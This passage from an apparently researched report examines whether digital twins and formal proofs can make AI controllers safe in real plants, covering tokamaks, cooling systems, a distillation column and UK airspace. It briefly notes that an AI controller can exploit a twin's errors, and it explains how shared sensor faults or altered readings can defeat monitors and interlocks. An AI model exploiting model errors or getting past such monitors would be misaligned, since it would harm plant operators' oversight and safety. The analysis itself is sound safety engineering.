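The expert panel used simulations to test what would have changed the outcome. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning machines to changes in speed, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe. The inertia result seems fairly robust, because extra spinning mass does not directly reduce high voltage. The reactive-power result is harder to check, because it concerns events that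 did not happen, and the size of the reserve needed depends on when each generator would have tripped.

The expert panel could not fully reconstruct the oscillations because the grid had too few phasor measurement units. Some shutdowns also remain unexplained, including those of 208 MW of small wind and solar installations that disconnected or quickly reduced their output just before the Granada trip. Demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW at the same time, partly because rooftop solar panels switched off. Neither the national operator nor the local network companies could see most of these panels, so the experts had to estimate the lost output, partly from inverter manufacturers' data.

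Some data existed but was hard to get. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that investigators were still missing information from Spanish companies by October 2025, although Portugal and France had supplied theirs on time. The final recommendations include a standing data-sharing arrangement and a procedure for saving a common model of the grid immediately after any major event. Without that saved model, investigators have to reconstruct the grid's state before they can simulate its failure.

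It is also unclear what the control room's own software was predicting. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that no report had documented which tools the Spanish operator had or how they performed. EPRI, a research institute, wrote the review for Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies with a stake in how the blame is divided, but this gap can be checked against the published reports. EPRI says such tools typically run every five or ten minutes, or when an event or operator triggers them. The collapse took about 90 seconds, so a tool on a five-minute schedule might not have run between the first trip and the blackout.

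A model can simulate this kind of cascade if it includes the relays. In *The Iberian Blackout*, Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate the voltage at every overvoltage relay after a possible event and check whether the relay would trip before the voltage controls respond. They tested the method on four standard grid models and on a larger one, with 2,000 connection points, that reproduces the mechanism of the blackout. The method flagged every event that caused a second trip within the relays' time window. But the relay settings in the test grids were known. In Spain, some trips broke the rules, and the same calculation could have missed them if it had used the required settings.

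### Which faults would better measurement have caught?

The faults in these models fall into four groups, and more sensors would have helped with only some of them.

| Fault | Examples | What could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong equations | The direct-current line, steam turbines and customer demand in 1996 | Fast recordings of earlier disturbances |
| Wrong settings | Voltage thresholds in NERC's sample; Spanish overvoltage relays | Reading the settings from the equipment |
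| Absent protection logic | Phase-jump trips at Odessa, if the models lacked the rule; chains of overvoltage trips in Spain | Manufacturers' documents, laboratory tests or records of earlier trips |
| Missing data | Rooftop solar and too few PMUs in Spain | More instruments and faster data sharing |

PMUs are most useful for finding wrong equations, but only when there is a disturbance to record. On a calm day, a steam turbine that would respond to a fall in frequency looks the same as one that wouldn't. Wrong settings are easier to find, because engineers can read a threshold from a relay without waiting for a disturbance, but they have to repeat the check after every repair and software update.

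Protection logic is harder to find from measurements because it has no effect until a reading crosses its threshold. Suppose the tank's cooling pump has a switch that stops it when the liquid reaches 70°C, and the twin's developers don't know about it. Years of logs at 60°C would be identical with or without the switch. If fouling then lowers UA to 3 kW/K, the twin predicts that the tank will settle at 73°C, and the basic proof still holds because UA is above 2.5 kW/K. In the real tank, the pump stops at 70°C. Heat still enters at 100 kW and C is 2,000 kJ/K, so the tank reaches 80°C after another 200 seconds and keeps heating.

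Small trips can reveal protection behavior missing from a model before it causes a disaster, if someone investigates them. EPRI reports that overvoltage had frequently disconnected generators and customers in Spain before the blackout, and the expert panel now recommends checking every unexpected generator trip during normal operation. At Odessa, a similar disturbance had already occurred in 2021. In both places, engineers could have used the earlier events to correct how the models represented protection systems.

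Some of the models' errors arose because grids depend on people and conditions that operators don't control. Weather and customers' habits changed demand in 1996, Spain's operators couldn't see the rooftop panels that households own, and NERC had to collect settings from many separate companies. A facility with one owner and no outside customers would have fewer such problems. But the direct-current line's controls and the inverters' phase-jump rule were inside purchased equipment, which a single owner could also install without knowing how it would behave.

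## How have AI controllers developed on simulators performed in real plants?

Fusion laboratories, building operators and a chemical company have let learned controllers run real equipment. Most of these controllers were trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts a neural network to score higher. The published results mostly show how well the controllers performed, which is only indirect evidence about the simulators or twins used to develop them.

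### Controlling a plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for fusion research. It uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. The plasma can escape control within milliseconds, and its sudden collapse, called a disruption, can damage the machine. Each run is called a discharge.

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network to control the center's tokamak, TCV. The network read magnetic sensors and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. They trained it entirely in a simulator that balances magnetic force against plasma pressure and models the coils as electrical circuits.

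The simulator left out how heat moves through the plasma, so the researchers varied the plasma's pressure, resistance and current profile between training runs, over ranges taken from past experiments. They also added the delays, sensor noise and voltage errors they had identified on the machine.

The researchers knew that the simulator was poor in some conditions, so they ended any training run that entered those conditions and gave the network a large penalty, a technique they called learned-region avoidance. They also used it to work around a hardware fault. When the current in a coil changes direction, TCV's power supplies can get stuck at zero if the requested voltage is too low. After the researchers penalised currents near zero, the network learned to request a higher voltage during the change.

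If the tank's twin ignored evaporation and was unreliable above 70°C, an engineer could likewise stop training whenever the simulated tank reached 70°C. The controller would learn to keep the tank cooler, but a disturbance could still push the real tank past that temperature, and the method doesn't address weaknesses in the twin that the developers haven't noticed.

The network ran on TCV without further tuning. A conventional controller started each discharge and handed over to the network after about 0.09 seconds. In the main test, which covered the next 0.9 seconds, the typical error was 0.62 kA in the plasma's current and 0.75 cm in its boundary, against targets of 5 kA and 2 cm. The boundary error is smaller than the roughly 1 cm accuracy of the method that locates the boundary, so the test could hardly have shown a better result. In another experiment, the network held two separate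 plasmas in the vessel at once for 0.2 seconds.

These figures measure the distance between the plasma and its target, not the simulator's error. Feedback can hide that error, just as it can hide fouling in the tank, so a controller can work well on the plant even if the simulator is fairly bad.

### Where simulators and tokamaks disagreed

Later experiments show the mismatch more clearly. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes controllers for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, trained on a simulator that includes heat transport. One controller held a plasma for three seconds, although no training run had lasted more than one second. But the plasma's pressure was higher than in the discharge used for training, and the controller supplied 15% less coil current, so the plasma's outer edge moved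 significantly closer to the wall.

In the original training, the simulated plasma cooled during every run. The researchers then changed the simulation so that the plasma's temperature and density stayed constant within a run but varied between runs. The new controllers kept the plasma's shape within 1.5 cm of the target and its centre within 1 cm, and changes in heating no longer visibly affected its position.

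The remaining error was in the position of the X-point, where the plasma's boundary crosses itself. It was typically off by 0.4 cm horizontally but 4 cm vertically. Subbotin and colleagues conclude that differences between simulator and experiment mostly limited the controllers' precision. The X-point's position depends on how current is distributed near the plasma's edge, which the training had not controlled. The average error over the whole boundary was usually within 1.2 cm for one of the new controllers, and would not have revealed a 4 cm error at one point.

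In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared their simulator with measurements before using it. Tall, narrow plasmas drift up or down faster and faster unless coils push them back. On EXL-50U, owned by the Chinese energy company ENN, 95 of 251 recent discharges ended in a disruption, and vertical drift caused 77% of those disruptions.

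Their simulator follows a recorded discharge and recalculates its equations from the recorded data every 10 milliseconds. For two discharges, they ran the machine's conventional controller in the simulator and compared the results with the recordings. To get good agreement, they had to add noise and multiply the simulated position signal by 2.6 for one discharge and 2.3 for the other. Without these corrections, the simulated plasma for the second discharge tended to swing widely or escape control, while the real one had stayed within bounds.

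So the corrected simulator could reproduce a discharge after it had happened. That makes it useful for training a controller, but it is weak evidence that the simulator can predict the next discharge, which might need a different correction.

The AI controller then took over in more than ten real discharges. For seven of them, Xing and colleagues compared the AI's control over 100 milliseconds (0.7 seconds in total) with the conventional controller's over the preceding 100 milliseconds. Both typically kept the plasma within 1–5 mm of its target, and the AI used less voltage in all seven. In one discharge, the AI kept running for another 100 milliseconds while the plasma's current was falling, and its control visibly worsened. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between model and plant.

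In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) trained a single network to control both the stored energy and the safety factor, a measure of how the magnetic field twists. They suggest that a controller trained entirely in simulation could transfer to real tokamaks, but they tested theirs only in simulation.

### Predictions made before the experiment

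Researchers test a simulator more rigorously when they record its predictions before the plant runs. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) did this for the rampdown, when operators reduce the plasma's current and end the discharge.

Wang and colleagues built a simulator of the TCV tokamak that combines physical equations with neural networks. They trained it on 311 past rampdowns, only five of which came from the high-performance conditions they were targeting. On 131 other rampdowns, its predictions for most of the important quantities were within tens of percent, though they say errors can be large in the worst 5% of cases. They then used reinforcement learning in the simulator to plan a rampdown in advance. People programmed the plan into TCV's conventional control system, so the neural network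 never controlled the machine directly.

The experiment used nine discharges, including two to fix an old software problem. The next discharge ended in a disruption. The gap between the plasma and the inner wall had differed slightly from the plan, which made the vertical instability grow about ten times as fast. The researchers then added a range of gap errors to the training, and a later discharge with similar gap errors had no such jump in instability. Adding these errors to the training is the experimental equivalent of enlarging the disturbance set in a proof, and the researchers did it only after a test on the real plant exposed an error that the original set had left out.

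For the last test, the researchers raised the plasma current by 20%, from 140 to 170 kA, a condition for which they had no rampdown data. Such increases can be risky. At JET, a larger European tokamak, a 15% increase in current had raised the share of discharges that disrupted from about 20% to about 50%.

Both discharges at the higher current ended safely. In one, the measurements mostly stayed within the simulator's predicted range. In the other, they strayed further because a heating beam failed and the plasma developed an instability that the simulator didn't include. A safety proof based on this simulator would not have covered that discharge. Wang and colleagues urge caution about their statistics because the sample was small.

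### Cooling without a twin

Cooling systems change much more slowly than plasmas, so trials can last for months. In the best-known example, Google reported in 2016 that recommendations from neural networks had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by 40%. Jadhav and Liu note that Lazic and colleagues later criticised the claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

By 2018 Google's AI was directly controlling the cooling in its data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count this as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it requires a public primary source that establishes the type of controller. That requirement may be too strict, because Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), many of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, describe their algorithm in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* as similar to the one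 in Google's data centres.

Luo and colleagues provide much better evidence about their own two trials, which they ran with the building-controls company Trane at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each change and compared hours with similar weather and demand. Energy use was 9% lower under the AI at one site and 13% lower at the other.

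No detailed simulator of either cooling plant was available, so the AI learned from each plant's own records and retrained every day. Its neural networks predicted the effect of each possible command on energy use and on 24 sensor readings that had to stay within limits.

The records were misleading at first because the rule-based controller had left many settings unchanged. A network could predict the records well while ignoring the settings altogether, so Luo and colleagues wrote tests based on engineers' knowledge. In one, they changed a chiller's temperature setting by half a degree Fahrenheit and checked whether the predicted energy use changed by about the right amount. They also found that sensors drifted and heat exchangers fouled, as in the tank, and that there were sudden jumps in the data when staff recalibrated or cleaned them.

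This trial was one of the most carefully measured, but it provides very little evidence about whether a controller proved safe on a twin would be safe in the plant. It shows that a company can improve a cooling system without a twin if the equipment tolerates some mistakes. The AI broke its limits on sensor readings about as often as the rule-based controller did.

Recent data-centre research has produced more methods than measured trials. Jadhav and Liu cite Zhan and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that a controller trained on existing records achieved savings of 14–21% in a production data centre. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that evidence from deployments has not kept up with the sophistication of the algorithms, and that researchers rarely connect the accuracy of their predictions to the energy actually saved.

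Zhang and colleagues propose using their data-centre twin to screen controllers. If a controller's setting falls outside the permitted range, software replaces it with the nearest permitted one. The twin then simulates several candidate controllers, and the company rejects any that break a temperature or power limit. This is a sensible precaution, but its value depends on the twin's accuracy. With a tank twin that overstated C, for example, the unsafe 300-second backup described earlier would still pass.

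*LC-Opt* (2025), which presents a simulated liquid-cooling system for data centres, proposes more steps between the simulator and the plant. The first is to test both the twin and the controllers on a small physical cooling rig. The AI would then run in a data centre in shadow mode, and after that it would control a non-critical part of the equipment under supervision. The rig would test the twin's response to the AI's own commands, which shadow mode can't do. It was still a plan when the paper was published.

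### Two valves on a distillation column

The longest continuous run was at a chemical plant in Japan. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article, the plant produces butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by distillation. Changes in temperature, heat supply and the incoming mixture all affect the product.

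Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, tested a reinforcement-learning controller on a distillation column for 35 days in early 2022. Plant staff had previously worked the valves by hand because conventional controllers couldn't manage them. The AI had to maintain the product's quality and keep the liquid in the column at a suitable level. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that a revised version started in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown, and operated two valves for the following year. The plant's owner, by then called ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system in March 2023 (Yokogawa, 2023). Jotup's repost of the announcement, *In a World First, Yokogawa's Autonomous Control AI Is Officially Adopted*, gives a 40% reduction in steam use compared with manual control.

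The companies reported these figures themselves, and the 40% is relative to manual operation. Still, a chemical company is unlikely to keep a controller for a year if it regularly spoils the product, so the case is decent evidence that the AI works in ordinary conditions.

The 35-day test is much weaker evidence about rare accidents. Yokogawa (2022) said the test had confirmed that such AI can be safely applied in a real plant. Even if nothing went wrong, 35 days of operation would only rule out, at 95% confidence, dangerous events more frequent than about one every 12 days on average. A trouble-free year would only rule out events more frequent than about one every four months. Operators of hazardous plants need accidents to be far rarer than that.

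### What did safety rest on?

The table compares the trials by how long the AI was in control and what protected the plant.

| Trial | Time under AI control | What protected the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma shape on TCV (Degrave and colleagues) | About 0.9 s in the main test | Penalties during training for breaking operating limits |
| Plasma shape on DIII-D (Subbotin and colleagues) | Up to 3 s | Training on varied conditions; an optional separate loop for vertical position |
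| Vertical position on EXL-50U (Xing and colleagues) | Up to 0.2 s in the discharge shown in detail | Voltage limits; return to the conventional controller after a set time |
| Rampdown on TCV (Wang and colleagues) | None; the AI planned in advance | Limits during planning; conventional control of the machine |
| Two cooling plants (Luo and colleagues) | Alternate days for three months | Fixed limits on commands; checks in the building's own control system |
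| Distillation column (Yokogawa) | 35 days, then about a year | The companies cite the field test itself |

None of these trials relied on a formal proof carried over from a twin, but an example may exist elsewhere. The trials come from fusion, cooling and one chemical plant, not from a systematic search for controllers with proofs. They don't include factory robot cells, where a twin might support a safety argument.

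Degrave and colleagues say that their controllers are "not guaranteed to avoid plasma disruptions". For a tokamak that can't tolerate certain disruptions, they recommend a simpler fallback controller or an interlock, a device that blocks dangerous operation. Subbotin and colleagues suggest that a fusion power plant could treat any departure from the conditions covered in training as a failure and activate its protection systems. Both suggestions follow the Simplex approach.

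In the cooling trials, Luo and colleagues could guarantee all 59 limits on the AI's commands, because software can check a command before sending it, without a model of the plant. They found it impossible to guarantee the 24 limits on sensor readings, which depended on how the plant would respond. Instead, they discarded any command that their networks predicted would break a limit, adding a margin for uncertainty, and accepted that the predictions would sometimes be wrong. A proof on a conformant twin could in principle guarantee the sensor limits.

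For tokamaks, the size of the plant model is a bigger obstacle to verification than the size of the network. The DIII-D controller has only 256 neurons between its inputs and outputs, fewer than some networks in the verification benchmarks described earlier. But the full EXL-50U model has 386 state variables, and every tool in those benchmarks failed on a drone model with 12 state variables.

Xing and colleagues also made a version of their model with two variables, which a verifier might handle. They used it to design a conventional controller, then tested the controller on the full simulation of a different discharge, where it never settled within 5 mm of its target. Adding a term that accumulates past errors and corrects for them solved the problem. This correction is simple and works well for control, but a proof on the two-variable model would still have to allow for the difference between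 that model and the full simulation that made the correction necessary.

### An argument for a twin of UK airspace

Developers who can't prove that a twin is accurate can still set out their reasons for trusting it and let others criticise those reasons. Project Bluebird is doing this for a twin of the airspace over England in which AI agents learn to direct simulated aircraft. The project is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which runs most of the UK's air traffic control. It plans a live trial of the agents in shadow mode.

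Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, describe the reasoning as an assurance case, a structured argument that divides one main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. The main claim is that the twin has "sufficient accuracy and fidelity for its intended uses", which are training and testing the agents. Four arguments support it:

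1. The recorded radar, weather and flight data match what happened.
2. The twin replays those records accurately.
3. Its predictions of where aircraft will go match the replays.
4. The connection between the twin and the agents preserves that accuracy, and people can assess the agents' performance and plans.

Each argument relies on the earlier ones being correct, which helps the developers find the source of an error. For example, if a simulated aircraft descends too early, the predictor may be wrong, or the records may show "descend now" when the controller said "descend when ready". A mistake in the data also weakens every argument that depends on it.

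The most detailed numbers are for Boeing 737-800s descending from cruising height. The twin uses standard equations for aircraft performance, with learned corrections to drag and airspeed. Keane and colleagues compared the spread of its simulated descents with that of real descents held out of training. For descent time, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 0.158, meaning that the share of simulated aircraft that had finished descending by a given time differed from the real share by at most about 16 percentage points. The simulated times would have to shift by an average of 32 seconds to match the real distribution.

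It is unclear whether that is accurate enough, because the researchers set no fixed threshold for these measures. They check whether the distributions appear similar and whether new versions of the predictor improve on old ones. They do require the twin's single best prediction of each flight to beat the industry's standard model, but a twin could do that and still be too inaccurate for an agent that has to keep aircraft 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart.

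Keane and colleagues don't yet claim that their twin has passed. Their argument sets out the evidence they still need, and it covers only accuracy, leaving safety for a later case with stricter thresholds. They are also unsure whether anyone can assess the twin separately from the agents, since the two together may behave in ways that neither does alone. In the simulations, aircraft in one sector of airspace can respond to an agent, while aircraft elsewhere repeat their recorded flights whatever the agent does.

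A twin that recalibrated its predictor from live traffic would also be difficult to certify. According to Keane and colleagues, European and US aviation guidance treats models that learn in real time as incompatible with current certification.

The airspace is closely managed. NATS has records of more than 20 million flights, and radar updates each aircraft's position about every six seconds. But the airspace isn't a closed system, because airlines load the aircraft and pilots decide how quickly to respond. Controllers also usually don't know an aircraft's mass. The developers leave emergency, military and police flights out of the twin's data, though real controllers have to deal with them. The twin could alert an agent when traffic or weather leaves the range its developers have checked, and the agent could then give up control. A human controller would have to be ready to take over, because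 the aircraft would still be in the air.

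## What does closing and instrumenting a facility add?

A closed facility is one whose owner limits, records and measures its inputs, contents and changes. The owner of a tank, for example, can decide what goes into it, while air traffic controllers can't decide how heavily an airline loads its aircraft. Closing a facility makes more of a proof's assumptions true and others easier to check. How much this helps depends partly on an old argument that nobody can verify a model of a natural system.

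### The argument from open systems

*Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that verifying something, in the everyday sense of showing that it is true, is possible only in a closed system. Here, a closed system is one whose parts are all independently established and known to be correct, as in mathematics. The paper's example is a person who promises to stay home and write if it rains, but when it rains, goes out because their mother has died. The promise was sincere but left out a circumstance. The prediction "At 100 kW the tank settles at 60°C" fails in the same way if someone shuts the cooling valve.

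Oreskes and colleagues were writing about models of groundwater and rock, including those for a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Geologists measure small samples and apply the results to blocks that can be kilometres wide. Several models can fit the same data, two errors can cancel without anyone noticing, and conditions change. They cite a review of five studies that compared models' predictions with what happened later, and none of the models had been accurate. Such models typically fail because the modellers misunderstood the system or didn't anticipate a change in it.

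An engineered facility avoids many of the practical problems. Drilling enough holes to measure a rock formation fully would alter the rock, but the owner of the tank can drain it, weigh the contents and refill it. The owner can also prevent some changes that a geologist can only try to predict.

Even in a closed facility, nobody can prove that a list of influences on the tank is complete, but closure can reduce the number of things that might invalidate a safety proof. The proof also doesn't need the twin to be exactly right. Steady readings can't distinguish a UA of 5 kW/K from a UA of 4.5 kW/K with some heat escaping through the walls, but the basic proof holds in both cases.

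*The Reliability of Computer Predictions* (Babuška and Oden, 2006) argues that people can check code and numerical solutions with a high degree of confidence, and that validating the model is the major bottleneck. Uncertain input data is a large part of that problem, and closing the facility reduces it more than any other part.

### Limiting what enters

The basic proof assumes that the cooling water is no warmer than 40°C. Suppose the water comes from a loop shared with other machines and can reach 55°C. At the 80°C limit, the exchanger has to remove 100 kW with a temperature difference of 25 K, which requires a UA of at least 4. An exchanger whose UA has dropped to 3.5 from fouling would fall short. If the owner gives the tank its own chiller and keeps the water at or below 40°C, a UA of 2.5 is enough.

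Restricting the liquids also shrinks the disturbance set. If staff can put in almost anything, the proof may have to allow for a reaction that gives off 25 kW. With a UA of 5 kW/K, this could make the tank 5 K hotter than the twin predicts, so the controller would have to keep the twin's tank below 75°C. A list of approved liquids might reduce the allowance to 5 kW, or 1 K, and the controller could then allow up to 79°C. The owner gets more performance from the same proof as long as the restriction holds, and a locked inlet valve is better evidence of that than a posted list.

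### Controlling what changes inside

An owner who has to approve every change knows about it beforehand, while drift detectors find it after the plant has started running with it. If someone proposes replacing the 100 kW heater with a 150 kW one, an engineer can work out that the basic proof would need a UA of at least 3.75. The safety trip, which takes 60 seconds to cut the heat, would have to act at 75.5°C instead of 77°C. Staff can update both numbers before they fit the heater.

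Change control could matter a lot, since equipment and process changes triggered 68% of the retrainings in Liveline's factories. It has to cover software too. One simple measure is to stop the AI controller from starting if any installed program or settings file differs from the version the engineers analysed.

*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) notes that simulations, monitors and safety cases may each contain a different interpretation of the same operating limit. If the twin assumes a full tank and the trip's set point assumes a half-full one, neither one shows the conflict on its own. A single register of assumptions would show it, but only if staff record what they do. Staff also have a reason to skip approval, because it slows repairs.

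### Measuring what crosses the boundary

Some assumptions can't be enforced, but instruments can check them while the plant runs. The table lists the enforcement measures and the checks for the assumptions in the tank's basic proof.

| Assumption | How the owner can enforce it | How instruments can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The heater supplies at most 100 kW | Heater rating and circuit breaker | Power meter |
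| The cooling water is at most 40°C | Separate chiller | Thermometer on the supply pipe |
| Nothing else gives off heat | Approved liquids, locked inlet | Heat entering compared with heat leaving |
| UA is at least 2.5 kW/K | Filtered water, regular cleaning | Heat removed, divided by the temperature difference |
| The liquid mixes well | Heater runs only if the stirrer does | Thermometers at several depths |

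The accuracy of the instruments limits how small a heat source the check for other heat sources can detect. Suppose the power meter has a standard error of 1 kW and the measurement of heat leaving in the water has one of 3 kW. Their difference then has a standard error of about 3.2 kW. An alarm set at three times that, 9.5 kW, would rarely sound by mistake. It would almost always catch a 19 kW reaction but would miss a 9.5 kW one about half the time.

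The proof therefore has to allow for about 19 kW of undetected heat, which could make the tank 3.8 K hotter than the twin predicts. This is just within the 4 K margin of a controller that keeps the twin's tank below 76°C. This calculation assumes a steady temperature. While the tank is warming up, the check also has to include the heat stored in the liquid, which requires knowing C.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for a British research programme on AI with safety guarantees, proposed this kind of monitoring, especially of a safety proof's claims about the environment. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a company could approve an AI system for a limited period, after which the system must pass verification again or shut down. Suppose engineers measure the tank's UA as 4, with a possible error of 0.3, and know that fouling lowers it by at most 0.2 a month. UA would then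 stay at or above 2.5 for six months, so the approval could last that long.

### Experiments that a grid operator could not run

The owner of a closed facility can also stage accidents safely. A proof about cooling failure requires the value of C, which steady readings can't determine. To measure it, the owner can turn the heater down to 20 kW, let the tank settle at 44°C and then stop the cooling for ten minutes. The tank would reach 50°C if C is 2,000 kJ/K and 56°C if C is 1,000 kJ/K, both far below the limit.

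This test wouldn't reveal a reaction that starts at 75°C, but heating a small sample of the liquid to 90°C in a laboratory could. Oreskes and colleagues argue more generally that agreement under varied conditions, including some that the site is unlikely to meet, is better evidence for a model's basic picture than more agreement under the usual ones. They were answering an argument that tests outside the conditions regulators care about waste resources. I expect such tests to be worth the resources for a twin that has to predict accidents.

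### What closure leaves

Instruments at the boundary can miss what happens inside. Suppose the stirrer stops and the heater warms only the nearest tenth of the liquid. With C at 2,000 kJ/K for the whole tank, that layer could go from 60°C to 80°C in 40 seconds, while the average temperature rises by only 2 K. Thermometers at several depths would help, but corrosion inside a pipe or a crack in a weld may go undetected until an inspection.

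Closing a facility slows some ageing, because filtered water leaves fewer deposits, but seals still harden and pumps wear. It does little about faults already in the equipment when it arrived, such as a pump's undocumented 70°C cut-out or the phase-jump rule in the inverters near Odessa. To find such faults, the owner can demand documents from the manufacturer and test the pump above 70°C before installing it.

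Maintenance staff have to pass the barriers to do their work, and one of them may close the cooling valve and forget to reopen it. The tank's control envelope already covers that mistake because it doesn't rely on cooling, but it doesn't cover a technician who fits a larger heater and bypasses the breaker.

The facility also depends on outside power and water. If the heater and the cooling pump share an electricity supply, a power cut stops both and the tank stays below its limit. If they have separate supplies, the pump can lose power while the heater keeps running. The proof has to include failures of each supply, alone and together.

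### Sensor faults that the whole system shares

More instruments don't help much if every safeguard relies on the same one. Suppose the tank is at 60°C, its only thermometer reads 55°C, and the twin, the controller and the monitor all use that reading. Once software has recalibrated the twin, the residual is zero. If the cooling then fails, a monitor set to act at 77°C won't act until the tank is really at 82°C, and the tank will reach 85°C before the heat stops.

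*Safe-SDL* lists sensor failures that corrupt the AI's world model among the main risks in automated laboratories. It recommends comparing the twin's predictions with observations and restricting operations when the two persistently differ. This is good advice, but the comparison would not trigger restrictions in this case because the predictions match the observations.

A second thermometer helps only to the extent that it fails independently of the first. Suppose each thermometer gives a dangerous reading once in 1,000 demands, and one failure in twenty has a cause that affects both, such as a technician calibrating them against the same faulty reference. Then they fail together about once in 20,000 demands, rather than once in a million if their failures were independent. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate redundancy with a car that has different kinds of sensor, such as a camera and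 radar. For the tank, a good second sensor would be a mechanical temperature switch with its own relay. An attacker who can alter the readings could deliberately make all the safeguards agree, so the owner has to protect the data network as well as the pipes.

Instrumenting everything also produces more false alarms. On a sensor read once a minute, the strictest drift test described earlier gives a false alarm about every 13 days. A plant with 1,000 sensors would have about 75 a day, and its operators would soon stop investigating them.

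### A closed room with new chemistry

In a self-driving laboratory, an AI model plans experiments and robots carry them out. The room can be almost completely closed, with known equipment, recorded stocks and no visitors. *Safe-SDL* proposes writing the laboratory's operating limits as a list of constraints on temperatures, pressures, the positions of robot arms, the order of steps and which chemicals may come into contact.

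Before each operation, software would lock the equipment involved and record its state. A twin would then simulate the whole operation, because an operation can pass through a dangerous state even if it ends in a safe one. The robots would start only if the simulation stayed within every constraint, and would stop if the readings departed significantly from the prediction. Afterwards, the software would check that the laboratory had reached the intended state.

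This procedure suits robot arms, whose motion engineers can model well, but is weaker for a reaction that nobody has tried. *Safe-SDL* would use simple models for routine work and detailed ones for new materials or possible runaway reactions. But a detailed simulation needs reaction rates as inputs, and adding detail won't supply rates that nobody has measured.

Limiting the quantities of reagents may be more useful. Suppose chemists can show that a reagent releases at most 3,000 kJ per kilogram, but don't know how quickly. If the tank is at 60°C with its heater off, adding 10 kg can warm it by at most 15 K, even if all the heat comes at once and the cooling has failed. The tank therefore stays below 80°C whatever the reaction rate. This doesn't cover toxic gas or pressure, which need their own limits, and for a truly new compound even the 3,000 kJ may be a guess.

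*Safe-SDL* would also let a laboratory move to greater autonomy after a record of safe work, typically hundreds of successful operations. At best, 300 successes in a row would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. They wouldn't show this if the next experiment used different chemistry, because the old experiments would no longer be a fair sample.

### The dispute over physical world models

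Dalrymple and colleagues think engineers can write adequate world models by hand where the "operating environment is known or controllable", as with controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars. They say engineers may not be able to do this for AI systems that deal directly with people, economies or ecosystems. A closed facility meets that condition. Cars seem a less convincing example, since nobody controls a public road.

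In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. The engineers behind the Perseverance Mars lander used a formal tool to check its software for internal flaws, but they had no proof that it would land. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk. He expects guarantees about physical behaviour to cover only rough approximations over short periods.

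Some of Dickson's objections, such as the difficulty of measuring starting conditions, are much stronger for his own examples than for a plant. He points out that mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, which is a good reason to doubt any proof about how a new virus affects people. The tank's starting conditions are a temperature, a liquid level and a few other readings. A barrier certificate also holds indefinitely if its assumptions stay true, but Dickson is right that the proof can't establish those assumptions.

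Defenders of formal methods reply that bridge engineers also work with simplified models, and most of their bridges stand for decades. Software could check that a new design follows the rules those engineers use. Critics answer that the rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to fall could follow every rule and still make it fall. An AI controller that exploits a twin's errors can cause a similar problem without intending harm.

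Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that a world model moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out what could go wrong. In a closed plant, that work overlaps a good deal with writing a proof, because engineers have to list what must be true for the proof to hold. But writing a proof doesn't prompt them to ask whether the pump has a hidden switch, so they still need a separate analysis of what could go wrong.

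Zou warns that accurate prediction isn't the same as assurance, meaning justified confidence that a system will stay acceptably safe. A learned world model may predict well without including its operating limits, causal relationships or assumptions. For example, a neural-network twin of the tank has no UA parameter to compare with the 2.5 kW/K limit. Closing the facility makes the limit easier to enforce, but engineers still have to write it down and connect it to the twin.

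### ARIA's change of course

The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, originally aimed to show AI managing something like an electricity grid, a supply chain or a mobile network with quantitative safety guarantees. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted an organisation to keep such a system in real use. He looked for applications that scientists already understood, could measure and could in principle predict, where the main difficulty was "just a lot of moving parts". A closed plant fits that description better than a grid, whose operators often lack accurate settings for equipment they don't own.

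In November 2025, ARIA dropped an £18 million machine-learning project and put the money towards tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had advanced faster than expected and that general models would probably soon gain many of the abilities the programme had meant to develop. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

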